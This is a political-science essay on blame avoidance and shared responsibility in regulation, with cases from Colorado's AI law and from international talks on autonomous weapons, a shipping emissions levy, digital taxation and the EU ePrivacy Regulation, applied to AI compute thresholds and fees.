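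In October 2025 Governor Polis handed the problem to a working group. The group published a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The bill was introduced on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The working group took months, but its proposal gave legislators a text that they could pass quickly and that none of them had to defend alone.

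The new law replaced the 2024 act before any of the act's duties had begun. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law removed the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with several other broad obligations. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must instead tell people when they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before taking the company to court.

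| Law | House vote | Senate vote | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | 41–22 | 28–7 | 1 February 2026 |
| 2025 postponement | 48–14 | 29–3 | 30 June 2026 |
| 2026 replacement | 57–6 | 34–1 | 1 January 2027 |

Support grew as legislators delayed and weakened the law. In 2024 most opponents were Republicans who disliked the regulation, but in 2025 nearly all were Democrats who disliked the delay. By 2026 hardly anyone in either party voted against the narrower law. Because the 2024 act had never applied, repealing it took away no protection that anyone had used, so legislators had little reason to fear opposition from the people who would have benefited from it.

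The politicians then claimed credit. Senate President James Coleman said that Colorado was "leading the way" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Rodriguez called his earlier law "pretty aggressive" and himself perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC described the new law as a repeal of significant protections and a further delay (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

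Legal pressure also played a part. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice were challenging Colorado's 2024 AI act in court, and in April 2026 a federal court suspended its enforcement, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Legislators might have replaced a law that the courts could strike down even if they cared nothing about blame. But the lawsuit can't explain the August 2025 postponement or the promise, a year earlier, to revise the law.

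### Telling blame avoidance from honest doubt

We can rarely observe a politician's motives. A legislator who sincerely thinks a rule is flawed and one who wants to avoid blame might both ask for more time, appoint experts or prefer a national law. In his *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser said that the 2024 bill had moved quickly and would have benefited from more reflection and feedback. Colorado's technology association had made a similar complaint before Polis signed the bill, and had called many of its requirements vague. These objections were reasonable, whatever other motives people had for making them.

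Political scientists have also applied "blame avoidance" very loosely, to pension cuts that governments hide in technical formulas, the creation of independent agencies, and ministers' excuses during a scandal. Hinterleitner distinguishes governments that plan a painful decision, which can choose its timing or hand it to someone else, from governments surprised by a controversy, which mostly have to argue their way out. Excuses during a scandal are therefore weak evidence that the government designed the policy years earlier to avoid blame. An independent agency may also protect politicians from blame even if they created it only for its expertise.

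If any action can count as blame avoidance, no evidence could disprove the theory. To test it, researchers need cases in which fear of blame and honest doubt would lead to different behaviour. A politician with honest doubts should change position when new facts about the rule appear, whereas one who fears blame should respond to elections and public attention. Private memos and early drafts can show whether officials gave the same reasons internally as in public. Researchers can also compare policy areas with different risks of blame, since politicians who fear blame should delegate more where the risk is higher.

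Weiser and Bennet were both running to succeed Polis as governor when they signed the letter asking for a postponement. Polis took the same position, although he could not run again in 2026 because Colorado doesn't allow a governor a third consecutive term. This counts somewhat against a purely electoral explanation, but Polis may have had other ambitions or cared about his reputation.

In Colorado, the working group used the extra time to write a new law, and removing the broad duty of care addressed the complaint about vagueness. Honest doubt explains these steps at least as well as fear of blame. But the new law could have kept the annual reviews in a clearer form, and removing them mainly saved companies money.

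Polis's decision to sign the law is harder to explain by doubt alone. He thought it needed significant improvement and could have vetoed it, as Governor Newsom did with SB 1047 four months later. He may have supported the law's aim and trusted the legislature to fix it in time. But signing also spared him an immediate conflict with the law's supporters, and the companies would not have to pay anything for at least 20 months.

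## Shared responsibility: why it can slow costly rules and why it can help them

Voters and companies could hold Governor Polis responsible for Colorado's AI Act because he signed it. When several parties decide together, it is harder to tell who deserves the blame, so each party risks less by supporting a costly rule but also risks less by doing nothing. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the parties have already agreed or are still waiting for one of them to start.

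### When each party waits for another to propose the rule

A group can fail to act even if every member wants the result. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which N people each gain b if at least one of them gives up c. If nobody does, nobody gains anything.

Suppose a compute threshold is worth b to each of several parties, but whichever proposes it will lose donations and votes worth c. If c is smaller than b, each party would rather propose the threshold than go without it, but would prefer that another party propose it.

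If all the parties behave alike, each must be indifferent between proposing and staying passive. A party that proposes gets b − c for certain. A passive party gets b unless all the others are passive too. If each stays passive with probability q, then

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody proposes is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party stays passive, if c/b = 0.2 | Chance that nobody proposes, if c/b = 0.2 | Chance that nobody proposes, if c/b = 0.5 |
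|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 46% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 20% | Close to 50% |

Each additional party could propose the rule, but it also gives the others one more party to rely on to propose it. In this model, the second effect is stronger.

The game lasts only one round, but a party that stays silent this month can still act next month. If the chance that none of the five parties acted were 13% each month, the chance of still having no proposal after two months would be under 2%. But parties that expect another chance lose less by waiting, so each is less likely to act now, and the game becomes a war of attrition.

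Parties no longer wait for one another if everyone knows who has to go first. In the EU that is the Commission, so no national government has to volunteer. Parties can also go first together. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyzes a version of the game in which the cost to each volunteer falls as more people volunteer. If the cost starts low enough, a larger group may then be more likely to succeed. Joint sponsorship of a bill, as with the FRONTIER Act, could work this way.

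People don't follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. Individuals did not become steadily less willing to volunteer as groups grew, and a higher cost discouraged them only in the smallest groups. The model explains why parties that agree on a rule might all stay silent, but its percentages don't reliably predict how often this happens.

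### Feeling less responsible in a group

Members of a group may also behave worse because they think their own choice makes no difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this in Bonn with surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have died. They gave 124 people, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of one mouse. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, but one person's agreement was enough to kill all eight mice.

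Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group lost its mice. People were more likely to take the money if they thought somebody else in their group would.

Suppose someone would need €40 to feel compensated for the death of the mice. That person would refuse €10 if deciding alone. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If the chance of that is below 25%, refusing prevents an expected loss worth less than €10, so someone who cares only about consequences takes the money. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice couldn't save the mice still refused the money.

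Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the group versions, the charity received €120 if all eight members gave up their €10, and nothing otherwise. Participants then played a second round that they had not expected, in which group members knew whether the charity had received their first donation.

| How people decided | Kept the money, first round | Kept the money, second round |
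|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| In a group, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Only those who chose first in their group | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the first round, people who chose first behaved much like people who decided alone. Falk and colleagues suggest they may have hoped to set an example, or may not have wanted to be the one who destroyed the donation. Once someone had destroyed it, almost everyone after them kept the money. Only 2 of the 30 groups that chose in sequence saved their donation in either round.

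Members of a forum that needs unanimity face a similar choice. If a government expects another government to block an AI safety rule, it can please its own companies by objecting too and feel that it has changed nothing. But diplomats know more about one another's positions than the students did, and they meet repeatedly. In the mouse experiment, participants received their money in sealed envelopes, so the result reflects how responsible they felt rather than how much they feared punishment.

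### Whom people punish for a joint decision

When people can punish the members of a group, they don't divide the blame evenly. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson had five decision-makers divide money between themselves and 18 or 20 recipients. The five shared 100 votes, and each could hold from 2 to 53. One of them proposed a division, which passed with at least 51 votes. Each recipient could then distribute up to 30 penalty points among the five at no cost.

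When the division was unfair, recipients mainly punished the proposer and, to a lesser extent, the member with the most votes. A member with only 2 votes received about a fifth of the punishment points after making the proposal, but almost none otherwise. A member with 53 votes could have blocked any proposal, but recipients punished that member no more than one would expect for having the most votes.

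In a second experiment, with 24 participants, a proposer whose unfair division passed received about 15 penalty points, while the other four people each received about 2. The proposer received almost as many points when the others voted the unfair proposal down, even in rounds where everyone then got an equal share. Proposers of a fair division received fewer than 2 points.

Duch and colleagues suggest that people may judge active steps more harshly than passive ones. If so, a party that proposes an unpopular safety rule risks blame even if the rule fails, and much more blame than a party that quietly withholds support from a popular one. Because fair proposals drew low penalties, a party may be able to safely propose a rule that most people think is reasonable, but the companies that would pay for it may not consider it fair.

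Recipients who didn't know the proposer's identity or anyone's voting weight used an average of 26.7 punishment points, compared with 29.2 when they knew both, a difference that was not statistically significant. Not knowing whom to blame therefore spread the punishment without reducing it much. That still makes a large difference to an individual party, because an equal share of 26.7 points is just over 5, far less than the 15 that a known proposer received in the second experiment.

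### Whether voters can tell which party is responsible

Voters rarely know who proposed a particular clause. Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tell which party made a decision. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, Powell and Whitten (1993) studied 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies and found that voters held governments responsible for the economy when it was clear who was in charge. The economy affected votes less when power was divided, for example among coalition partners or between two chambers with different majorities.

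Later studies disagree about how much formal rules matter. *Clarity of responsibility* (2013), which used surveys from 27 European countries, found that voters could hold a government to account mainly when it was united and easy to identify, and that the formal division of power had no direct effect. *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote* (Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck, 2017) analysed a large set of elections and found some signs that the economy's influence on votes varied with clarity of responsibility. But neither institutional rules nor the way parties shared power significantly changed the overall effect of economic growth on the vote.

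How coalition partners behave may therefore matter more than the constitution. According to *When Marriage Gets Hard*, voters punish governing parties more for a poor economy when the partners are in open conflict, because voters can then see what each party did. In that case, partners who share responsibility are punished equally. Without conflict, voters punish the governing parties only lightly, and the prime minister's party slightly more than the others.

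All of these studies concern the economy or public services, which voters experience directly. Few people would notice a change in a compute threshold, but developers can trace their costs to a vote. Shared responsibility should therefore protect politicians better from angry voters than from developers.

### Why a party that governs alone may avoid costly decisions

In *Imposing Losses in Pension Policy* (1993), Weaver and fellow political scientist Paul Pierson compared pension cuts in Britain, Canada and the United States. They argued that a party that governs alone can pass cuts more easily but has more to fear from voters, because it can't blame a partner or another branch of government.

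In 1985, Brian Mulroney's Conservative government proposed to stop Canada's public pensions from keeping up fully with inflation. It held about three quarters of the seats in the House of Commons, more than enough to pass the plan, but dropped it within weeks after pensioners protested. Margaret Thatcher's government avoided much of the blame for its own pension cuts by postponing most of them.

The political scientist Jared Finnegan found a similar pattern in climate policy. In *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking* (2022), he compared high-income democracies and found that some with proportional representation imposed higher climate costs on consumers. He argues that parties in these systems are less likely to lose their place in government after a small loss of votes, so they can risk imposing costs on voters. Many of these countries also have a tradition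 of negotiating with organised business and labour, which can help governments win industry's consent.

Finnegan's result applies more directly to an AI tax that consumers pay through higher prices than to an audit that a few developers pay for. Protection from voters doesn't help a government much if the main opponents are companies that threaten to move their investment. Countries with proportional representation also differ in other ways that could affect climate policy, such as how much people trust the state, so comparing countries can't show how much of the difference in climate policy comes from the electoral system.

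### Compensating those who lose

Parties that share power can also win the consent of those who would lose from a rule by compensating them. In *Reform Capacity*, the political scientist Johannes Lindvall argues that a government with concentrated power can pass reforms by ignoring the losers, while governments that share power more often compensate them.

Suppose an audit rule is worth 50 to party A's supporters and 20 to party B's, but costs party C's supporters 30. The net gain is 40. If A and B have a majority, they can pass the rule without compensating C's supporters. If C has a veto, A and B must offer it benefits worth at least 30, such as public money towards the cost of audits. All three can still gain if arranging the compensation wastes less than 40.

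*Six Obstacles for Political Reforms* (Lindvall, 2021) describes a labour reform in Sweden. In December 2020 two large blue-collar unions accepted changes to labour law that reduced job security. In return, employers promised new training programmes and new rules on working hours and fixed-term jobs. Four parties had prepared the reform in a political agreement in January 2019, which took a long time to negotiate, partly because the two parties outside the government feared that the two inside would use their control of the state bureaucracy to their own advantage.

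Compensation can also defeat the purpose of a reform. Lindvall mentions European governments that encouraged early retirement in response to unemployment in the 1970s and 1980s. This later proved so expensive that it led to new demands for reform. In AI policy, raising a compute threshold until it exempts the companies that object would compensate them but remove the protection. Paying part of their audit costs would keep the rule intact, although taxpayers might ask why they should subsidise very rich companies.

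*How Reforms Fail*, a chapter of Lindvall's book, argues that the losers from a reform will reject compensation if they don't expect to receive it. A developer might accept federal audits in exchange for Congress preempting state laws, but a later Congress could keep the audits and end the preemption. *Power Sharing and Reform Capacity* (Lindvall 2010) argues that power-sharing works well only if the losers are confident they will keep their veto. Lindvall also thinks it helps if one level of government controls everything in the bargain. That condition is hard to meet in the United States, where states can write their own AI laws unless Congress or a court stops them.

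Lindvall's research project studied trade, taxation, education, social policy and the labour market. According to *The Reform Capacity of Governments*, a summary of the project published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, governments that shared power often managed large reforms by compensating the people who lost out. When they could find and agree on suitable compensation and make credible promises, they sometimes did better than single-party governments.

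### Emergencies and long-term investments

In *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, Andersson and Lindvall (2018) use a model with two parties and two periods to explain why sharing power might help with some problems and hurt with others. Each party is equally likely to lead in the second period, whoever led in the first. The leading party governs alone if power is concentrated, but both parties must agree to any change if power is shared.

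Suppose a policy costs 10 now and returns 15 later, and the two parties want completely opposite things from government. In the model, a party gets nothing from the return if its rival governs alone and spends it on policies the party opposes. A party governing alone therefore expects only half of the return, or 7.5, and rejects the policy. If the parties share power and keep policy halfway between their positions, each values both the cost and the return at three quarters of the full amount. Each then weighs a cost of 7.5 against a return of 11.25, so both accept.

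This argument applies only partly to AI safety, because a catastrophe harms a party's supporters no matter who governs. A party that pays for prevention still benefits from it when in opposition. The argument applies better to an office with broad powers to supervise AI companies, because a party may fear how its rivals would use those powers.

The result reverses in some emergencies. Suppose strict temporary limits on training large models are needed after a serious incident, and one party dislikes them. A party that governs alone can adopt the limits and lift them when the danger has passed. When the parties share power, the reluctant party may block the limits because the other could later veto their removal. An expiry date would reduce this fear, since the limits would end unless both parties agreed to extend them.

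Andersson and Lindvall allow exceptions to their argument that sharing power makes governments slower in a crisis and more far-sighted otherwise. At some levels of disagreement between the parties, sharing power works better for both kinds of problem. A governing party that is very unlikely to lose office also has more reason to invest when it governs alone. Their prediction about crises is consistent with what Alesina and colleagues found about budget deficits under single-party majorities.

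### A compute threshold with one sponsor or five

The experiments on blame allow a comparison between a compute threshold that one party proposes and one that all parties propose together. Suppose five parties each value the threshold at 4, and adopting it causes a total of 10 units of blame. In the second experiment by Duch and colleagues, the proposer received about 60% of the punishment and each of the others about 10%. Politics may divide blame differently, but these shares are a rough guide.

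| | Value of the threshold | Blame | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party proposes: the proposer | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| One party proposes: each other party | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All five propose together: each party | 4 | 2 | 2 |

No party would propose the threshold alone, although all five would gain if they proposed it together. If the threshold were instead worth 7 to each, a lone proposer would gain 1 and each of the others would gain 6. In Diekmann's game, the benefit b is then 6 and the extra burden of proposing c is 5, so the chance that nobody proposes is about 80%. Shared responsibility slows the rule at this stage because each party hopes to benefit while another takes most of the blame.

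To sponsor the rule together, each party has to find out whether the others would join. Asking in private is safer, because a party that raises the idea publicly may become known as its proposer even if the talks fail. Lindvall also argues that private negotiations make reform easier, but acknowledges that this conflicts with the public's wish for openness. Safety advocates have particular reason to worry about private talks, because the parties can also use them to weaken a threshold without revealing who asked for it.

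A coalition agreement lets every party sign at the same time, but the parties share the blame for a costly rule only if the agreement specifies the rule's threshold, duties and start date. Otherwise, the party whose minister later proposes those details may still take most of the blame.

Once all the parties have signed, shared responsibility starts to help the rule. None of them can easily campaign against a threshold it sponsored, and a developer that wants to punish one of them cannot do so by supporting a rival among the five. This protection is weaker if a large party stays outside the agreement and promises repeal. It may also fail if the sponsors quarrel in public. If voters treat AI rules as they treat the economy, a partner that attacks the joint decision could increase the blame on all the partners, including itself.

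Sharing responsibility also protects parties that agree to weaken a rule. Colorado legislators, for example, voted nearly unanimously to replace the state's AI Act with a narrower law, so neither political party could easily attack the other for it.

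## Consensus among states: autonomous weapons, a shipping levy and digital taxes

Parties in a coalition cabinet have already agreed to govern together, so they can share the blame for a costly rule. States negotiating a treaty have no such agreement, and a government that dislikes the result can usually refuse to join. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, who studied fisheries negotiations in the North-East Atlantic, concluded that when a rule needs every significant party's consent, states adopt only what the "least enthusiastic party" will accept. He called this the law of the least ambitious program.

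### When the least willing state decides

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz list the assumptions behind Underdal's argument: a rule needs the consent of every state it would bind, each state judges the rule only by its consequences for itself, and the states consider the proposal on its own merits. If supporters offer a reluctant government money or a concession on another subject, they may get a stronger rule.

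Underdal later added that only an indispensable state has a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect even though the United States rejected it.

Consensus is slightly weaker than unanimity. The chair usually declares consensus if nobody formally objects, so a government can let a text pass without supporting it. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) suggests that the chairs of UN climate talks could openly invite reluctant governments to do this. But a determined government can still object.

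States often seek consensus even when they could vote. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements that compares the rules written into treaties with those governments actually used.

| Decision rule | Share of rules in treaties | Share of rules used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | 47% | 79% |
| Qualified majority | 22% | 8% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |

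Majority voting lets the other states overrule the least willing one. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree unanimously on catalytic converters for small cars. They adopted an ambitious rule only after switching to majority voting, though other factors also helped. Majority voting also makes existing rules easier to weaken, as in the earlier example of parties choosing a rule between 0 and 10.

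The order of votes can also affect which rule passes. Suppose one government prefers a strict rule and another a mild one, but each would accept either rather than have none. If they vote on the strict rule first, the government that prefers the mild one can reject it, knowing the other will then accept the mild rule. If they vote on the mild rule first, the government that prefers the strict one can do the same.

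The table compares three international negotiations and a regional one in the European Union.

| | Autonomous weapons | Price on ship emissions | Taxing rights over large digital firms | EU ePrivacy Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Armed forces and arms makers, by giving up weapons | Shipowners, and probably their customers | Very profitable multinationals, and the countries that now tax them | Advertisers, publishers, and messaging and telecoms companies |
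| Decision rule | Consensus | Two thirds of those voting, but members prefer consensus | Consensus, then national ratification | Qualified majority of governments, majority in Parliament |
| First proposal | Talks agreed in 2013 | By 2010 | 2019 | January 2017 |
| Missed dates | Treaty by the end of 2026 | Adoption in October 2025 and December 2026 | Signing in 2022, 2023 and June 2024 | Start in May 2018 |
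| State in December 2026 | Talks continue until 2028 | Talks resume in April 2027 | No treaty in force | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Whom critics blame | Mainly Russia, also the United States | The United States and Saudi Arabia | Often the United States | No single government |

### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A new protocol would need consensus among the 128 member states.

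UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolution could not start negotiations under the weapons convention.

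The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, where about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

Delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

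The result fits Underdal's argument fairly well. Before the conference, the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would bind anyone. The reluctant governments could accept more work on the text as long as that question stayed open.

Russia received much of the blame. Diplomats said its objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, also reported that Russia had dragged out the talks, but that the United States did not support binding rules either. When one government is sure to object, others that share its view can avoid attention by saying less.

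The supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as some observers and former military officials have suggested. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A hundred willing states could therefore bind themselves without restraining some of the largest arms producers.

These talks show what a consensus rule can do, but they provide less evidence about the effect of a visible cost, because a ban would mainly deprive governments of a military advantage. Governments might resist a ban even if it saved them money.

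### A price on ship emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, came much closer to adopting a fee. Its Net-Zero Framework would set a limit on greenhouse gas emissions from marine fuel that tightens over time, and charge ships that exceed it. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

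Bloomberg's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025) put the potential charge at $380 per ton. A ship with 5,000 tons of chargeable emissions a year would owe $1.9 million. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels, and several European and Pacific governments also wanted the money to help countries exposed to climate change.

Governments had proposed charges on ship emissions by 2010 but set the subject aside in 2013. In April 2025 they approved the text of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The supporters included the EU countries, China, India and Japan, according to Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year*. Several Pacific countries abstained because they thought the text was too weak. The IMO then called a special session for October to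 adopt the framework.

Adoption required two thirds of the parties present and voting. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could still overturn a successful vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. This gives countries with large shipping registries, such as Liberia and Panama, far more influence than their single votes alone would.

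Before the session, the United States threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and other retaliation against countries that supported the framework. It also worked with Saudi Arabia to change the acceptance procedure. Normally the rules take effect unless enough governments object. Under the change, governments would have had to accept the new rules explicitly, and any that did not respond would have counted as refusing.

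On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk, explains that the IMO's rules put procedural motions first. Delegates therefore voted on the delay and did not get to vote on the framework.

The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* in Lloyd's List. It needed a simple majority of the 106 votes cast, or 54, whereas adopting the framework would have taken 71 votes out of 106. If four of the 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed.

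Russia, Saudi Arabia and other large oil exporters voted for the delay. So did China, India, Liberia and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, according to Little Bunker (2025), reposting a Climate Home News article. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained, and most EU countries voted against it.

Some governments that voted for delay were under pressure or unsure what each vote would mean, so their votes did not necessarily show opposition to the fee. The postponement may also have saved the framework from outright defeat. Atchison (2025) wrote in *IMO* that neither side seemed to have a winning majority on adoption.

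In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. A group of oil-producing countries demanded that any agreement be reached by consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the next regular meeting, which ended on 1 May, delegates kept the framework as the main text but allowed rival proposals. They again avoided a vote, according to Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026).

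By September, observers thought at least two thirds of the states supported a central system for collecting the charge and rewarding clean ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. If they were right, supporters might have won a vote. But the IMO dropped the adoption session planned for 4 December, and its Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said he preferred consensus to a rushed decision that left members divided (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΙΜΟ* (2026)).

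The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reported that the December talks produced a three-page outline instead of an agreed legal text. Delegates will meet again in April and October 2027. If they adopt the rules that year, they could enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships might first have to comply in 2030, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

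The shipping industry did not lead the resistance. Large ships last about 25 years, so an owner wants to know the rules before choosing an engine. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed by both postponements. But in May it had argued that many governments could not accept the framework without changes.

The strongest opponents of the shipping levy were oil producers, which would lose sales if ships switched fuels. Chip makers or data centre owners could likewise become the strongest opponents of AI rules if they lose more business than the developers that have to comply.

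### Taxing rights over large digital firms

A country may be unable to tax the large profits a company earns from customers there if the company has few staff or offices in the country. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed giving the customers' countries a share of the tax. More than 130 governments agreed on the main terms in October 2021.

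The plan, known as Amount A, covers companies with annual revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. It lets the countries where their customers live tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%. For example, a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit has €20 billion in profit above the 10% threshold, so those countries could tax €5 billion.

Other countries would have to give up some tax on the same profit to avoid taxing it twice. The plan would therefore cost both governments and companies money, and a finance ministry can calculate its losses as easily as a company can.

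The agreement needed a treaty, and under the draft published in October 2023, the treaty could not take effect without the United States. The countries that ratify it must together hold at least 600 of 999 points, which mostly reflect where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points, which leaves 513 for all other countries combined. The US Senate would also have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote.

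The consultancy A&M Tax said the talks were at an impasse at the end of 2025 and blamed complicated rules as well as political differences. Some countries worried about their tax revenue or doubted that the plan was worth the administrative work. Others turned to digital services taxes, which a country can impose on its own. In October 2026 the countries in the talks asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026).

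The OECD's other tax project made faster progress because it depends less on every country joining. It aims to make multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. A country may choose not to adopt the tax, but other countries may then collect the difference, so staying out doesn't protect its companies.

The United States obtained an exemption in another way. Members of Congress drafted retaliatory measures against countries that taxed American companies under these rules, and in June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, according to *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* (Sarson, 2026). In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted the change.

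ERR's *OECD lihtsustas globaalseid miinimummaksu reegleid* reported that Estonia, too, agreed only after the European Commission promised to study the tax's effects and consider extending the country's temporary exemption. An Estonian official argued that such a complicated system made little sense for the six large groups headquartered there.

### The ePrivacy Regulation

The EU's ePrivacy Regulation shows that a technology rule can stall even when consensus isn't required. The European Commission proposed it in January 2017 to hold services such as WhatsApp to the same confidentiality rules as phone calls and to update the rules on tracking people online. The Commission wanted it to apply from May 2018.

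The European Parliament agreed on its position within nine months. The Council, where national governments could decide by qualified majority, took just over four years. Governments disagreed about when companies could track users or analyse data about their communications, and about how long police should have access to such data. The two institutions then failed to agree on a final text.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and newer laws had made the text outdated. A directive from 2002 remained in force, so the companies that opposed stricter rules lost little by waiting.

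Responsibility for the delay was also hard to assign. A different government takes over the Council's presidency every six months, and Portugal's, the ninth to handle the proposal, was the first to get the member states to agree on a position. Each earlier presidency could pass the proposal to the next without having defeated it.

### Consensus rules and pressure from a powerful state

Under majority voting, a government that wants to stop a decision has to persuade or threaten others. The United States lobbied for months before the IMO vote, which suggests that it did not expect its own objection to be enough.

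Open votes can make such threats more effective. Suppose a fee would bring a country benefits worth B, but its own vote has only a small chance d of deciding the outcome. If voting for the fee creates a probability s of sanctions that cost S, the country does better by not supporting the fee when

s × S > d × B.

If B is $100 million and d is 2%, a vote for the fee is worth $2 million to the country. A 5% chance of sanctions costing $50 million means an expected loss of $2.5 million, so the country withholds its support even though it wants the fee. If its vote were certain to decide the result, the threat would have to be 40 times as large to have the same effect.

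The IMO used the same basic voting rules in April and October 2025, so those rules can't explain why support fell in between. American pressure is the most likely reason, but governments were also voting on different questions. In April they approved a text that needed another vote to become law. In October they expected the next decision to be final, and they voted on delaying it, which is easier to support than rejecting it.

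Consensus became more important at the IMO after the threats worked. The members looked for a text that everyone could accept, which gave the United States and Saudi Arabia some of the power of a veto. This may still have been sensible, because a fee adopted over the objections of large shipping registries might not have survived.

Any one state could block an agreement in the weapons talks, and Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, so removing American opposition would probably not have changed the result. The digital tax plan depended on American consent because many of the affected companies are based in the United States. The signing dates that negotiators missed all fell during Biden's presidency, before Trump returned to office and rejected the OECD's tax deal.

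The ePrivacy Regulation failed even though it did not require unanimity and no single state dominated the negotiations. Governments can disagree about a complicated rule for years under any voting system, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the delay in the other negotiations to the consensus requirement or American pressure.

### An international compute limit or fee

The digital tax plan may be the closest guide to which governments matter for an AI agreement. The IMO's fee would cover thousands of ships, but only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and most of them are in the United States and China. An agreement on the largest models would need the support of those two governments more than that of a hundred others.

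An agreement could be faster if only a few governments have to consent at first, because they can negotiate among themselves and invite others later. But each of them then has a veto, and each may believe it would lose more than the others by accepting a limit.

A fee on AI companies needs less international cooperation than a limit on training. Each country could charge the companies for sales to local customers, much as some tax digital services now, although the American response to the minimum tax suggests they should expect retaliation. A limit on the computing used to train a model offers little protection if one capable state refuses it, because companies there could train the models that other states had prohibited.

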